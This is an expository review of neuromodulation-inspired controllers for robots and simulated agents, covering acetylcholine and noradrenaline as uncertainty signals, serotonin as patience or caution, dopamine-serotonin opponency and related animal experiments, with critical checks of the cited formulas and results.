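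Acetylcholine strengthens visual input relative to the frontal neurons' own connections, as in Hasselmo's account. Noradrenaline returns learned connections to their original values, so the agent forgets where it used to expect the light. It also excites the acetylcholine neurons.

They act together at one point, the input to the parietal neurons that aim the head:

input = (ACh + NA) × vision + (1 − (ACh + NA)) × expectation

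If acetylcholine is at 0.2 and noradrenaline at 0, the agent relies 20% on what it sees and 80% on what it expects. If a jump then raises noradrenaline to 0.7, the agent relies 90% on what it sees.

Avery and colleagues report about 80% correct responses when the scatter was 1° and about 40% when it was 40°. The 80% is close to the maximum, because the simulation includes a 10% chance of no response on each trial. They also say the results agree with the rats' performance on a similar task.

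They then disconnected each chemical in turn. Without acetylcholine, the agent gave 6–7% fewer correct responses when the scatter was low and 10% fewer when it was high. Without noradrenaline, it did just as well at low scatter. At high scatter, the effect was marginal and did not meet the stricter threshold used to allow for multiple comparisons. But the agent kept turning its head to where the lights used to be, a behaviour that the percentages barely reflect.

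Removing noradrenaline also disturbed acetylcholine. The acetylcholine level stayed high in the last half hour, as if the lights were still unpredictable, although they hardly varied. The frontal neurons still encoded old expectations, so too many of them were active and kept exciting the acetylcholine neurons. Yu and Dayan had found the same effect in their simulation, which makes it a fairly robust prediction of the theory. An experimenter could test it by recording from both systems in an animal.

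The two simulations differ in how noradrenaline responds to unreliable cues. In Yu and Dayan's model, it eventually returns to baseline because the agent has learned to expect failures. In Avery and colleagues' model, the bursts continue for as long as the lights are widely scattered, so ordinary variation still counts as surprise. Connections that habituate at different speeds separate expected from unexpected uncertainty only approximately.

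The agents also choose differently. Avery and colleagues' agent picks its head direction at random, in proportion to each direction's estimated probability. People often do this as well, and it is called probability matching. With the arrow that is right 80% of the time, a matching agent would follow it 80% of the time and be right on 68% of trials (0.8² + 0.2²). Yu and Dayan's agent always chooses the most likely option and would be right on 80%.

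### Guessing what someone wants

Xinyun Zou, a doctoral student of Krichmar's, applied the theory to a harder problem in which the agent doesn't know its goal. Zou wrote the resulting 2020 article with Soheil Kolouri, Praveen Pilly and Krichmar, and *Neurorobotic Investigation of Biologically Plausible Neural Networks* (Zou, 2021) reprints it.

In the first experiment, a neural network receives two handwritten digits covered in visual noise. It has to guess whether the goal is to pick out the even, odd, low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9) digit, then name the digit that fits its guess. It gets a positive result only if both the goal and the digit are right.

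To focus on one digit, the program runs the image network backwards from the guessed goal to find the pixels that support it, and subtracts those that support other goals. It then runs the network forwards again on the highlighted pixels. When the guessed goal is correct, the program identifies the right digit 87–95% of the time, depending on the goal.

The guess comes from four acetylcholine units, one per goal, and the softmax rule usually picks the most active. A single noradrenaline unit tracks surprise. After each trial, the program updates the unit for the guessed goal (ACh) and the noradrenaline unit (NA):

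| Result | ACh for the guessed goal | NA |
|---|---|---|
| Right | × 1.4, up to 10 | × 0.7, down to 0.25 |
| Wrong | × 0.9 | × 1.1, up to 1 |

The program resets everything if

NA > M / (0.5 + M)

where M is the average of the four acetylcholine units. A reset returns those units to 1 and noradrenaline to 0.25, so all four goals are equally likely again. It leaves the network's knowledge of digits untouched.

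For example, suppose the current goal's unit is at 10 and the others are at 1 when the goal changes. The reset would come after 12 errors if the network kept selecting the old goal, but the network would often select another goal before then. After nine errors, the old goal's unit is down to about 3.9, and the softmax rule selects a different goal about 29% of the time.

The main goal changed every 400 trials or so. On some trials, the opposite goal applied instead, such as odd when the main goal was even, so even a correct belief about the main goal sometimes led to an error. These are the averages over ten runs for each level of reliability:

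| Trials on which the main goal applied | Right goal guessed | Right goal and digit | Trials needed to adjust to a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 86% | 21 |
| 85% | 80% | 73% | 29 |
| 70% | 66% | 59% | 48 |

A program that was given the main goal and always chose it would be correct on 99%, 85% and 70% of trials. The network had to find the goal again after each change, but was only four to seven percentage points less accurate.

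Zou also compared the network with a simple rule that keeps the current guess after a success and picks at random after any failure. When the reliability varied during a run, the simple rule got both the goal and the digit right on about 65% of trials, compared with 76% for the network. The simple rule adjusted to a new goal faster, in 23 trials instead of 30, but did worse overall because it gave up a good guess after every chance failure, a mistake that a measure of expected uncertainty should prevent.

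Removing the noradrenaline unit lowered the score from 76% to 72% and lengthened the adjustment from 30 to 54 trials. Without resets, an acetylcholine unit that has been wrong many times can end up close to zero. A unit at 1 needs seven correct guesses to reach 10, but a unit at 0.01 needs 21. Removing the acetylcholine units made the guesses random. Zou interprets these results as showing that both systems are necessary, but noradrenaline seems useful rather than necessary. The acetylcholine result is weak evidence about uncertainty, because those units hold everything the network has learned about the goal, and any agent would guess at random without such a record.

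In the second experiment, a Toyota Human Support Robot had to work out whether a person wanted to eat, work on a computer, read or say hello. The robot guessed an action, drove to the middle of a classroom and took three pictures from different angles. It searched the pictures for an object that suited the action, such as an apple for eating. It then fetched the object, or pointed at it for objects such as a laptop, and the person answered yes or no. The desired action changed every 50 trials.

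Over five runs, the robot chose the wrong action on 23.8% of trials and was wrong about the object 30.6% of the time. It took an average of 13 trials to adjust to a new action. That is about a quarter of each 50-trial block, so most of the wrong choices probably came during this adjustment. The person always wanted the current action, but a "no" was still ambiguous because the robot might have chosen the right action and misidentified the object. Thirteen trials is slow for a household robot that needs to notice when someone has finished eating and wants to read.

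Performance also depends heavily on the size of the updates. *Neuromodulated Goal-Driven Perception in Uncertain Domains* (Zou, Kolouri and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version, used much smaller steps. It multiplied noradrenaline by 1.02 after an error instead of 1.1, so noradrenaline needs 50 errors in a row to rise from 0.25 to 0.67, instead of 11. The early version found the main goal and the right digit on only 67% of trials at 99% reliability and 37% at 70%. Both versions state that a wide range of values gives stable results, which may be true, but performance can be stable and still poor.

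Acetylcholine also has a different meaning in Zou's network than in Yu and Dayan's theory. In the theory, it rises when a cue becomes less reliable. In the network, the activity of each acetylcholine unit rises when its goal succeeds, so it measures confidence, although the article describes it as tracking expected uncertainty.

The reset formula comes from Yu and Dayan, but this change reverses its effect. If acetylcholine is a cue's failure rate, the threshold is 0.02 for a cue that is right 99% of the time and 0.29 for one that is right 80% of the time, so less surprise is needed to give up on the more reliable cue. In Zou's network, the threshold is 0.67 just after a reset and 0.87 when one unit is at 10 and the others are at 1, so a confident network starts out harder to reset. The network still adapts well, but its success isn't evidence that acetylcholine in the brain signals expected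 uncertainty.

### Uncertainty as an attraction

Animals sometimes seek out uncertain options. In a 2016 experiment cited by Zou, Naudé and colleagues found this behaviour in rodents and linked it to acetylcholine receptors in the ventral tegmental area, one of the main sources of dopamine. *Modeling uncertainty-seeking behavior mediated by cholinergic influence on dopamine* (Belkaid and Krichmar, 2020) presents a model in which acetylcholine makes uncertain options more attractive by acting on dopamine neurons.

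A simplified formula (a sketch of the idea, not their model's equations) adds a bonus to each option's average reward:

score = average reward + φ × variance

Here φ stands for acetylcholine's influence on dopamine. Suppose one option always gives 0.6 points and another gives 1 point half the time and nothing otherwise. The second option has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. With φ at 0, the agent prefers the safe option. With φ at 1, the gamble scores 0.75 (0.5 + 0.25), so the agent prefers it despite its lower average.

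Here, more acetylcholine makes the unreliable option more appealing, whereas in Yu and Dayan's theory it reduces trust in a cue. This can help an agent notice when a poor option has improved. But the variance of a fair gamble never goes away, so with a fixed φ the agent would keep choosing the gamble long after it had learned the odds. Lee and colleagues' agent avoids this because it explores only in response to uncertainty that more experience can remove.

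### Merging the two chemicals

CARL-Roomba adds acetylcholine and noradrenaline into a single signal. Little is lost by this, because the robot makes no predictions and has no learned expectations for a separate noradrenaline unit to reset. Even Avery and colleagues add the two chemicals where both have the same effect, which is to favour vision over expectation.

Summing acetylcholine and noradrenaline becomes a problem once the robot can learn, because a controller that receives only the sum can't distinguish situations that call for different responses. If acetylcholine is at 0.5 and noradrenaline at 0.1, the sum is 0.6, and it stays 0.6 if the values are swapped. In Yu and Dayan's terms, the robot in the first case has an unreliable cue that hasn't changed, so it should keep its belief but rely on it less. In the second case, the cue is reliable but has probably just changed, so the robot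 should drop its belief and learn again.

Merging acetylcholine and noradrenaline also rules out some of the most useful comparisons with animals. In Avery and colleagues' simulation, losing acetylcholine makes the agent worse at detecting scattered lights, while losing noradrenaline makes it return to old places. Acetylcholine also fades faster in that simulation, with a time constant of 1.25 seconds, compared with 10 seconds for noradrenaline. An experimenter can't produce the two behavioural effects separately in CARL-Roomba.

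The reward-switching task that Krichmar suggested for a learning version of CARL-Roomba would show the difference. If the robot cleared its memory whenever the combined signal passed a fixed threshold, a low threshold would make it forget a good location after a few ordinary failures, while a high one would let it keep returning to an empty location, much as the car did on the grass.

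## Serotonin as caution and serotonin as patience

Krichmar's group used the name serotonin for two different functions in its robots. In CARL-Roomba, serotonin makes the robot drop what it is doing and retreat to a wall or its dock. In a robot that the group drove through two parks six years later, serotonin makes it keep looking for a destination it hasn't found.

### A robot that gives up on waypoints

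*Neuromodulated Patience for Robot and Self-Driving Vehicle Navigation* (Xing, Zou and Krichmar, 2019) describes the park robot, a six-wheeled chassis steered by an Android phone. The robot had to visit GPS waypoints in order. They were about 50 to 60 metres apart on the park's paths, and each counted as reached when the robot's GPS reading was within 20 metres of it.

During a search, the program compared a random number with a "probability to wait", which fell as time passed. If the number was higher than this probability, the robot gave up and headed for a randomly chosen waypoint nearer the end of the route. It could not give up on that replacement or on the final waypoint.

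In a fairly flat park in Encinitas, California, the robot made six runs with low serotonin and six with high. It skipped nine waypoints with low serotonin, after searching for 68 seconds on average, and two with high serotonin, after 97 seconds. With only eleven skips, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in fifteen even if the setting made no difference. But there is little reason to doubt the difference, because the program should produce one in this direction.

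The second park, on the university's campus in Irvine, lies in a hollow among tall buildings, which made the GPS unreliable. The robot made four runs there, all with high serotonin, and took shortcuts on every one after failing to find a waypoint for about 98 seconds. On one more run, it steered by camera, using a neural network that had learned to stay on the path. It reached every waypoint and finished in 6 minutes 40 seconds, while the runs with shortcuts averaged 6 minutes 1 second.

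The second park had no low-serotonin runs, so the experiment doesn't show whether patience helped there. I would guess it didn't, because searching for another half a minute does little to correct a bad GPS signal.

Serotonin in the park robot was a setting that the experimenters chose before each run, and nothing that happened in the park could change it. In CARL-Roomba, a flash of light raises the serotonin level, which then falls over time. Xing and colleagues suggest that a later version of the park robot could tie patience to the battery level or let a learning algorithm set it.

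### The waiting formula

The probability to wait comes from an experiment by Doya's group. In *Reward probability and timing uncertainty alter the effect of dorsal raphe serotonin*, Miyazaki, Miyazaki and colleagues (2018) used mice whose serotonin cells they could activate with light. A mouse held its nose in an opening to wait for a food pellet, and the researchers measured how long it stayed on trials when no food came.

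Activating the serotonin cells lengthened the mice's wait from 6.95 to 7.89 seconds when food came on 75% of trials, always after three seconds. Activation had no significant effect when food came on only 50% or 25% of trials, even with three pellets instead of one. It made the mice wait 12% longer when the food always came after six seconds, and 34% longer when it came after two, six or ten seconds at random.

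Doya had proposed that serotonin sets the discount factor, but Miyazaki and colleagues concede that simple discounting has trouble explaining these results. They suggest instead that serotonin raises the animal's confidence that food is coming at all. In their model, the mouse starts with a probability p that this is a trial with food. After waiting for a time t with no food, its belief B has dropped to

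B(t) = p(1 − f(t)) / [p(1 − f(t)) + (1 − p)]

Here f(t) is the probability that the food, if it was coming, would have arrived by now. The chance of continuing to wait at each decision is

P(wait) = 1 / (1 + e^(−50B(t)))

The mouse is practically certain to stay when B is 0.5, and its chance of staying falls to one half when B reaches 0. The chance never goes lower, but the model mouse decides ten times a second, so at that point it has only a 1 in 32 chance of staying another half second.

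The version in the robot preprint has no minus sign in the exponent, and it uses f(t) where the original has 1 − f(t). Without the minus sign, the probability of waiting can't exceed one half, and it falls as serotonin rises. At the start of a search it would be about 0.36 with low serotonin and 0.25 with high, so the robot would give up almost at once. This contradicts the preprint's own curves, in which the robot waits longer when serotonin is higher.

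The robot almost certainly didn't run the printed formula. Xing and colleagues assumed that the time to reach a waypoint has a mean of 40 seconds and a standard deviation of 20, and set p to 0.50 for low serotonin and 0.95 for high. With these numbers and ten decisions a second, the mouse formula gives median giving-up times of about 68 and 94 seconds, close to the recorded averages of 68 and 97. The preprint also describes a simpler calculation, multiplying the likelihood by p without the division. Even with the signs corrected, that would give about 61 and 69 seconds. Miyazaki had shared his code with the group, so the mistake is probably only in the write-up.

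The robot's "low serotonin" is still an odd match for the mouse result. The mouse simulation represented stimulation as a rise in p from 0.75 to 0.95, but the robot comparison starts from 0.50, and stimulating real mice had no significant effect when food came half the time. If the robot comparison had started from 0.75, raising p would have delayed giving up by about 15 seconds instead of 26.

### Serotonin as the expected cost of a fight

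Between 2010 and 2013, Derrik Asher, Andrew Zaldivar and others in Krichmar's laboratory built game-playing agents in which serotonin stood for the expected cost of an action. *A dynamic, embodied paradigm to investigate the role of serotonin in decision-making* (Asher, Craig and colleagues, 2013) reviews these experiments.

In the Hawk-Dove game, two players reach a territory and each chooses to "escalate" (fight for it) or "display" (back down or share). If only one escalates, that player takes the whole territory. If both display, they split it. If both escalate, they fight and risk injury. The experimenters could raise the chance that an injury would be serious.

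The agent had one unit for expected reward, labelled dopamine, and one for expected cost, labelled serotonin. Both learned their predictions from the payoffs. Higher average activity across the two units also made the agent more decisive, as in Krichmar's 2008 proposal. The sensory and inhibitory connections had their ordinary strength when the average was 0.1 and five times that strength when it was 0.5.

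A made-up example shows why the cost unit matters. Suppose the territory is worth 10 points and the opponent escalates half the time. Displaying then earns 2.5 points on average. Escalating earns 3 points on average if a fight costs 4, slightly more than displaying, but loses 5 if a fight costs 20. An agent that ignores costs would value escalating at 5 points in both cases and would always escalate.

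The simulated agent behaved similarly, tending to escalate when its reward unit was more active than its cost unit and to display otherwise. When the experimenters disabled the serotonin unit, the agent almost always escalated. It behaved in these ways even though the reward and cost units were not directly connected.

The group then tested eight healthy adults, who played Hawk-Dove and Chicken, in which two toy cars drive towards each other and each player decides whether to swerve. They played against both simulated agents and robots on two days, once after tryptophan depletion. Depletion lowered tryptophan in the blood to 5–8 micromoles per litre, compared with 51–182 on the control day. The model had predicted that depletion would make the players more aggressive, but their aggression did not increase significantly.

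The human players did change strategy against an aggressive version of the agent with its serotonin unit disabled. They stopped repeating whatever had just worked and began copying the agent's last move. Asher and colleagues relate this to the way people with depleted tryptophan reject unfair offers. However, the result comes from comparing two opponents, so it shows how people respond to an aggressive machine, not what serotonin does in people.

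A second analysis sorted the players into two groups, one more aggressive after depletion and one less. The researchers argued that the small sample did not weaken this analysis, because it used many decisions from each person. Many decisions do give a good measure of how someone played on a given day, but each person had only one depleted day and one control day. Practice, mood or an ordinary change of mind could also have made the two days differ. Depletion may affect people in opposite ways, but a sample of eight is too small to establish that.

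The later Stag Hunt agent used a different kind of cost, an expected reward that didn't arrive. In this game, two players can catch a stag together or a less valuable hare alone, and a player who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. After several failed stag hunts, the cost signal should push the agent towards the hare.

The Stag Hunt agent and the park robot both pursue something valuable that may not come, but a stronger "serotonin" signal makes the agent more likely to give up and the robot more likely to carry on.

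### What the opponency theory proposed

CARL-Roomba and the game-playing agents both draw on the idea that serotonin is dopamine's opponent. The best-known mathematical version is by Daw, Kakade and Dayan (2002), in *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine*. It adds one term to the prediction error:

δ = r − r̄ + V(s′) − V(s)

The new term r̄ is the long-run average reward per time step. In this theory, the tonic level of serotonin represents r̄, and dopamine bursts represent the rest of the formula.

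Suppose a reward of 1 point comes at random on one step in five, so the average reward r̄ is 0.2. If no cues predict the reward, each reward produces an error of 0.8 and each empty step an error of −0.2. If the rewards stop, every step produces a negative error, starting at −0.2, until the average comes down. Daw and colleagues connect this with frustration, the unpleasant feeling of losing a steady supply of rewards.

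They also proposed that tonic dopamine would signal the average rate of punishment, as tonic serotonin would for reward. They speculated that bursts of serotonin would signal errors in predicted punishment.

Avery and Krichmar correctly describe tonic serotonin as tracking reward and tonic dopamine as tracking punishment, but Krichmar and Hwu reverse these roles. The reversed version fits CARL-Roomba, whose tonic serotonin rises after a frightening flash. In the actual theory, a series of frightening events would raise tonic dopamine, so the theory does not support the robot's most distinctive feature.

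It doesn't easily explain patience either. An animal that waits gives up what it could have earned elsewhere, so waiting is less worthwhile when the average reward, r̄, is higher. If r̄ is 0.2 points a second, waiting 30 seconds means giving up 6 points, which is worth it for a reward of 10. If r̄ is 0.5, it means giving up 15, and the animal should leave. So if activating serotonin cells simply raised the estimate of r̄, the mice should have waited for less time, but they waited longer.

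Dayan himself later rejected the 2002 account. Boureau and Dayan (2010), in *Opponency Revisited*, call it "not tenable", partly because it ignores unlearned responses such as freezing at a threat. They separate two dimensions that the simple theory had combined, valence (from punishment to reward) and action (from holding back to acting vigorously). Animals tend to link reward with action, a pairing often associated with dopamine, and punishment with holding back, a pairing often associated with serotonin. But an animal may also have to keep still to get a reward or run to avoid harm.

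The uses of serotonin described so far cover all four combinations:

| Case | At stake | Effect of more serotonin |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk-Dove agent | Harm | Holds back from fighting |
| CARL-Roomba | Harm | Drives to the wall or dock |
| Waiting mouse | Reward | Keeps still for longer |
| Park robot | Reward | Keeps driving towards the same waypoint |

### Could one account cover both?

An old theory holds that serotonin inhibits behaviour. That would explain the Hawk-Dove agent and the mouse, which both hold back, but not the other two machines, because more serotonin makes them drive somewhere.

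Farsightedness better explains both patience and caution. Suppose an action earns 4 points now but leads to a 10-point injury five steps later. If the injury is discounted like a delayed reward, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would avoid the action and one with 0.7 would take it. Raising the discount factor therefore makes an agent both more patient and more careful about delayed harm. *Serotonin and dopamine unifying affective activational and decision functions* (2010) similarly argues that attitudes to delay and risk could both follow from one mechanism, though with many caveats.

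But the harm in CARL-Roomba's pen is immediate, since the light is already on when the robot reacts to it. The controller makes no predictions that a discount factor could apply to, and the mouse results also cast doubt on discounting as an explanation.

The account that replaced it, which links serotonin to confidence in a coming reward, fails in a different way. A robot more confident of finding something good should be quicker to cross the pen, so serotonin would make it bolder.

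None of these covers both robots as their designers built them. Yet serotonin does seem to produce both caution and patience in animals. Miyazaki and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Ohmura and others in which activating serotonin cells with light made mice more anxious. Serotonin might have both effects because it acts in different places. *Serotonergic projections to the orbitofrontal and medial prefrontal cortices differentially modulate waiting*, a follow-up by Miyazaki's group, found that serotonin fibres to the orbitofrontal cortex and the medial prefrontal cortex (mPFC) influence waiting in different ways. CARL-Roomba's serotonin unit excites only the mPFC units, so the robot lacks the route to the orbitofrontal cortex.

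### What recent experiments support

Until recently, researchers couldn't control dopamine and serotonin cells separately in the same animal at the same time. Robert Malenka's laboratory at Stanford managed it with mice in which one colour of light affected the dopamine cells and another affected the serotonin cells. The Transmitter's *Dopamine ‘gas pedal’ and serotonin ‘brake’ team up to accelerate learning* describes the results.

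When a mouse consumed a reward, dopamine release rose and serotonin release fell in part of the nucleus accumbens, a region of the striatum involved in reward learning. When researchers countered both changes by damping the dopamine cells and stimulating the serotonin cells, the mice failed to learn a conditioning task. Countering only one change weakened learning but didn't stop it. Given a choice of corners in a room, mice also preferred one where they received more dopamine and less serotonin over those where only one of the two changed.

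This is good evidence for opponency, at least in reward learning, but it doesn't show that serotonin inhibits dopamine directly, as it does in CARL-Roomba. In a follow-up study, *Dopamine and serotonin inversely modulate D2 medium spiny neurons to regulate cocaine*, Cardozo Pinto, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked at the cells that receive both chemicals. The striatum has two main kinds of output cell, named D1 and D2 after their dopamine receptors. In brain slices, dopamine made D1 cells more active and D2 cells less active. Serotonin made D2 cells more active and had no significant effect on D1 cells.

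To test whether this matters for behaviour, the researchers disabled one serotonin receptor, 5-HT2C, in one kind of cell at a time and gave the mice a small dose of cocaine. Mice without the receptor on their D2 cells developed a stronger preference for the place where they had received the drug. Removing it from D1 cells made no difference. So serotonin normally limits cocaine's rewarding effect, at least partly through D2 cells.

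A rough formula shows how such a circuit could work. Let D be dopamine and S be serotonin. If D1 cells promote reward and respond to D, and D2 cells oppose it and respond to S − D, the net effect is

D − (S − D) = 2D − S

Raising dopamine or lowering serotonin increases the result, and doing both increases it more than doing either alone. A robot with this circuit would show opponency even if its dopamine and serotonin units were not connected.

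A direct connection may also exist. Daw and colleagues cite an experiment in which serotonin receptors weakened the excitatory input to dopamine cells. They note much less evidence that dopamine inhibits serotonin, which somewhat supports CARL-Roomba's one-way link.

The Stanford experiments provide little evidence about withdrawal. They tested how strongly a reward affects learning and preference, and weakening that effect is different from creating a drive to hide. Malenka doubts that the finding is a general principle. Ilana Witten, a neuroscientist at Princeton who was not involved in the research, pointed out that in another area, the lateral habenula, serotonin should promote dopamine activity.

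Other recordings fit the idea of serotonin as caution less well. *Striatal Serotonin Release Signals Reward Value* reports that serotonin rises in the striatum when an animal expects a reward, and rises more for rewards the animal values more. This seems to conflict with the fall that the Stanford group saw, but the two groups may have measured different parts of the striatum or different moments, one when the animal expected food and the other when it ate. A signal that grows with the value of a coming reward would fit patience much better than fear. Patience also fits two earlier studies cited by Miyazaki and colleagues, in which 79% and 90% of the recorded serotonin cells stayed active while animals waited for a delayed reward.

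### What a single serotonin unit leaves out

Mice have 14 genes for serotonin receptors. Cardozo Pinto and colleagues found seven widespread in the striatum's output cells and an eighth in a small group of them. Some of these receptors excite a cell and others inhibit it, and the mixture varies with cell type and position. D1 cells have several receptors whose effects may largely cancel out, which could be why serotonin barely changed their activity.

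The effect of a serotonin receptor can also depend on what the animal is doing. In *The Serotonin 1B Receptor Modulates Striatal Activity Differentially Based on Behavioral Context*, Ng, Sharma and Nautiyal (2026) recorded from mice without the 1B receptor as the mice acted, received rewards or waited. Losing the receptor changed the activity of striatal output cells differently depending on the situation.

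More serotonin doesn't always produce more of the same effect. Avery and Krichmar describe a detailed model of the prefrontal cortex in which both too little and too much serotonin cause errors in remembering a location. They also mention that dopamine cells in the striatum can sometimes take up serotonin, so the two systems are not completely separate.

A robot can represent some of this variety with one serotonin unit. If the unit excites some of its targets and inhibits others, the same rise in serotonin can have different effects in different parts of the controller. CARL-Roomba already has a simple version of this, in which serotonin excites the cautious units and inhibits dopamine. A further connection could add patience by making the current goal harder to abandon.

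However, all these connections would carry the same signal at the same time. If some serotonin cells respond to a threat while others respond to a coming reward, one unit can't represent both. Miyazaki and colleagues list recordings of serotonin cells responding to rewards, punishments, cues and movement, and think differences between the cells may explain some of this variety.

The problem would appear in a robot that used one serotonin unit for both caution and patience. Suppose a light flashes while the robot is searching for a waypoint. The flash raises serotonin, which strengthens both its tendency to retreat and its tendency to keep searching. Its next action would depend on which of the two connections the designer had made stronger. With two serotonin units, the flash could raise caution without raising patience.

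## Other chemical controllers, and what a body adds

CARL-Roomba's controller does not track the robot's needs. Only lights, bumps and objects affect its simulated chemicals, so the robot looks for its charging dock when its serotonin is high, whether its battery is full or nearly flat. Other researchers have based their controllers on a machine's needs, the anatomy of one brain circuit or a theory of emotion, and these controllers behave and fail quite differently.

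### When a shortage changes perception

Lola Cañamero's group at the University of Hertfordshire works with motivation-based controllers. A robot with such a controller monitors internal variables, such as energy, that must stay within limits. The controller combines each variable's deficit with what the sensors detect to produce a motivation, and the strongest motivation determines what the robot does.

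*Hormonal Modulation of Perception in Motivation-Based Action Selection Architectures* adds artificial hormones that adjust this process. A made-up formula shows how that could work:

motivation = deficit × (1 + cue)

Here the cue is how strongly the robot perceives what it lacks, from 0 to 1. Suppose a robot has a food deficit of 0.5 and a water deficit of 0.6, and perceives food strongly (0.6) and water faintly (0.1). Its hunger is 0.8 and its thirst is 0.66, so it eats. If the water deficit releases a hormone that makes the robot four times as sensitive to signs of water, the water cue becomes 0.4 and thirst rises to 0.84. The robot then goes to drink, even though its deficits and surroundings haven't changed.

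The group tested its hormones on robots in changing, unpredictable surroundings and analysed the behaviour that emerged as the hormones interacted with the rest of the controller. In *Introducing Neuromodulation to a Braitenberg Vehicle*, French and Cañamero (2005) tried neuromodulation on a much simpler machine, whose sensors connect more or less directly to its motors. A simple model of neuromodulation gave the vehicle foraging behaviour.

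Like CARL-Roomba's tonic serotonin, an artificial hormone can bias many later decisions, but its level depends on the robot's own condition. Among the Irvine machines, the phone-controlled car comes closest to this, because its dopamine signal depends on how low its energy is. A starving rat has good reason to cross open ground sooner than a well-fed one, but CARL-Roomba has no equivalent of hunger.

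### A robot with too little or too much dopamine

Tony Prescott's group at the University of Sheffield modelled a single circuit, the basal ganglia, in much more anatomical detail. Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, describe a small Khepera robot with a gripper that behaves roughly like a hungry rat in an unfamiliar box. It starts with high "fear" and follows the walls. As fear fades and "hunger" grows, it looks for a foil-covered cylinder, picks it up and drops it in a lit corner, which reduces its hunger. (Light marks the safe places here, whereas in CARL-Roomba's pen it is the threat.)

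Five routines compete to control the robot: seeking a wall, following a wall, seeking a cylinder, picking one up and depositing it. Each has a salience, a weighted sum of what the robot senses and how afraid and hungry it is. The model basal ganglia keep a brake on all five and release it for the most salient one. For each routine, the program calculates

e = 1 − y/y₀

where y is the braking signal and y₀ is its value when no routine has any salience. It limits e to between 0 and 1, multiplies the routine's motor commands by it, and adds up the commands from all five. A half-released brake therefore gives slow movement, and two released brakes give a mixture of two movements. CARL-Roomba can't do either of these things, because it always runs one routine at full strength.

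Dopamine is a constant, λ, that the experimenters set before each trial. The program multiplies the input to the D1 cells, which release the brake, by 1 + λ, and the input to the D2 cells, which strengthen it, by 1 − λ. D1 cells therefore respond to their input about 1.1 times as strongly as D2 cells do at a λ of 0.06, 1.5 times at 0.2 and about 2.3 times at 0.4. More dopamine makes every routine easier to select, including the fearful ones, whereas in Krichmar's robot it favours only the bold pair.

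Prescott and colleagues ran five two-minute trials at each of 18 dopamine levels, and 26 more at levels where the results were mixed. A trial counted as a success if the robot first found and followed a wall and later put a cylinder in a nest corner.

| λ | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| 0.03–0.06 | Barely moved; stood still for an average of 38 seconds per trial at 0.03 and 14 at 0.06; never succeeded |
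| 0.09–0.12 | Moved slowly and abandoned actions partway through; never succeeded |
| 0.15–0.18 | Sometimes succeeded |
| 0.20–0.28 | Succeeded in all 30 trials |
| 0.31–0.43 | Mixed up its movements; failed occasionally at 0.31 and 0.34, and more than half the time at 0.40 and 0.43 |
| 0.46 | Never succeeded |

It also succeeded in all five trials at 0.37, which is probably luck, given the failures on either side.

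Some failures came from the robot's body. At a λ of 0.12, the robot usually gripped a cylinder but gave up before raising its arm. The lowered arm then blocked its infrared sensors, so the robot detected the arm as an obstacle and circled slowly until the trial ended. With too much dopamine, interference from other routines made the gripper close on air. The robot then searched again, found the same cylinder and missed again.

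Low dopamine predictably slows the robot, since the brake directly scales motor speed. The interaction with hunger is more informative. At a dopamine level of 0.15, the robot found its first cylinder after 67 seconds on average in successful trials and 52 seconds in failed ones. It was hungrier by the later time, and the stronger salience made up for the weak dopamine. At 0.40 and 0.43 the pattern reversed, with averages of 37 seconds in successful trials and 63 in failed ones, because greater hunger also made the competing routines interfere more.

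The low-dopamine half of this resembles a feature of Parkinson's disease, in which the striatum loses dopamine. Patients who can hardly start walking sometimes move almost normally in an emergency, such as a fire. The resemblance is qualitative, but the model gives a reason why the same dopamine level could be disabling at one moment and adequate at another.

### The Irvine scheme on other robots

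At Georgia Southern University, Cameron Muhammad and his supervisor Biswanath Samanta rebuilt Krichmar's 2012 controller. *Control of autonomous robots using the principles of neuromodulation* (2013) describes a first version with simple neurons on a single robot. By 2014, Muhammad had the controller running on up to four TurtleBots at once, each with a Kinect depth camera and a laptop that communicated wirelessly with other computers.

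He also replaced the simple neurons with spiking ones, using a model by the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich. Instead of a single activity number, an Izhikevich neuron has a voltage v and a recovery variable u, which change according to

v′ = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I
u′ = a(bv − u)

where I is the input. When v reaches 30 millivolts, the neuron fires, v drops to a value c and u rises by d, which makes it harder to fire again straight away. The constants a, b, c and d determine whether the neuron fires steadily, in bursts or in some other pattern. The program can then represent activity by how often a neuron fires.

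Muhammad tested risk-averse, risk-taking and "distracted" robots with both kinds of neuron, alone and in groups, such as two risk-averse robots with two risk-taking ones. None of the robots needed training. This suggests that the scheme depends more on its wiring than on the details of its neurons, and isn't tied to one brand of robot. The tests don't replicate the open-field results, though, because they varied the robots' temperaments and numbers instead of repeating Krichmar's conditions.

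Krichmar's controller has no event for "another robot", so in a group, each robot can presumably register the others only as objects or bumps.

### Eight emotions on a cube

NEUCOGAR ("neuromodulating cognitive architecture") starts from emotions, whereas the controllers so far produce behaviour that people may describe with emotion words. *A Cognitive Architecture for the Implementation of Emotions in Computing Systems* (Vallverdú, Talanov and colleagues, 2016) bases NEUCOGAR on a cube that Hugo Lövheim proposed in 2012. The cube's axes are serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline, and each corner represents one of the eight basic emotions in the psychologist Silvan Tomkins's theory.

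| Serotonin | Dopamine | Noradrenaline | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Shame |
| Low | Low | High | Distress |
| Low | High | Low | Fear |
| Low | High | High | Anger |
| High | Low | Low | Disgust |
| High | Low | High | Surprise |
| High | High | Low | Joy |
| High | High | High | Interest |

In this scheme, fear combines low serotonin with high dopamine. At those levels, CARL-Roomba would leave the wall and drive towards the object in the middle, behaviour Krichmar labels "curious". The two schemes conflict on what these chemicals do, unless they describe different parts of the brain or different kinds of fear.

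Vallverdú and colleagues propose that each chemical should also change how a computer uses its resources. Dopamine would increase processor use and the amount of stored data. Serotonin would increase processor use and the number of connections between parts of the system. Noradrenaline would concentrate computing power and memory on the current task.

Vallverdú and colleagues built and tested one of the three axes, dopamine, in a computer simulation with no robot. The simulation covered the pathway from the substantia nigra to the striatum and on to the thalamus and motor cortex, and ran for one simulated second. They released dopamine at 400 milliseconds, and the thalamus and motor cortex fired more until about 550 milliseconds. They count this extra firing as a rise in computing power and describe it as confirmation of the model for fear.

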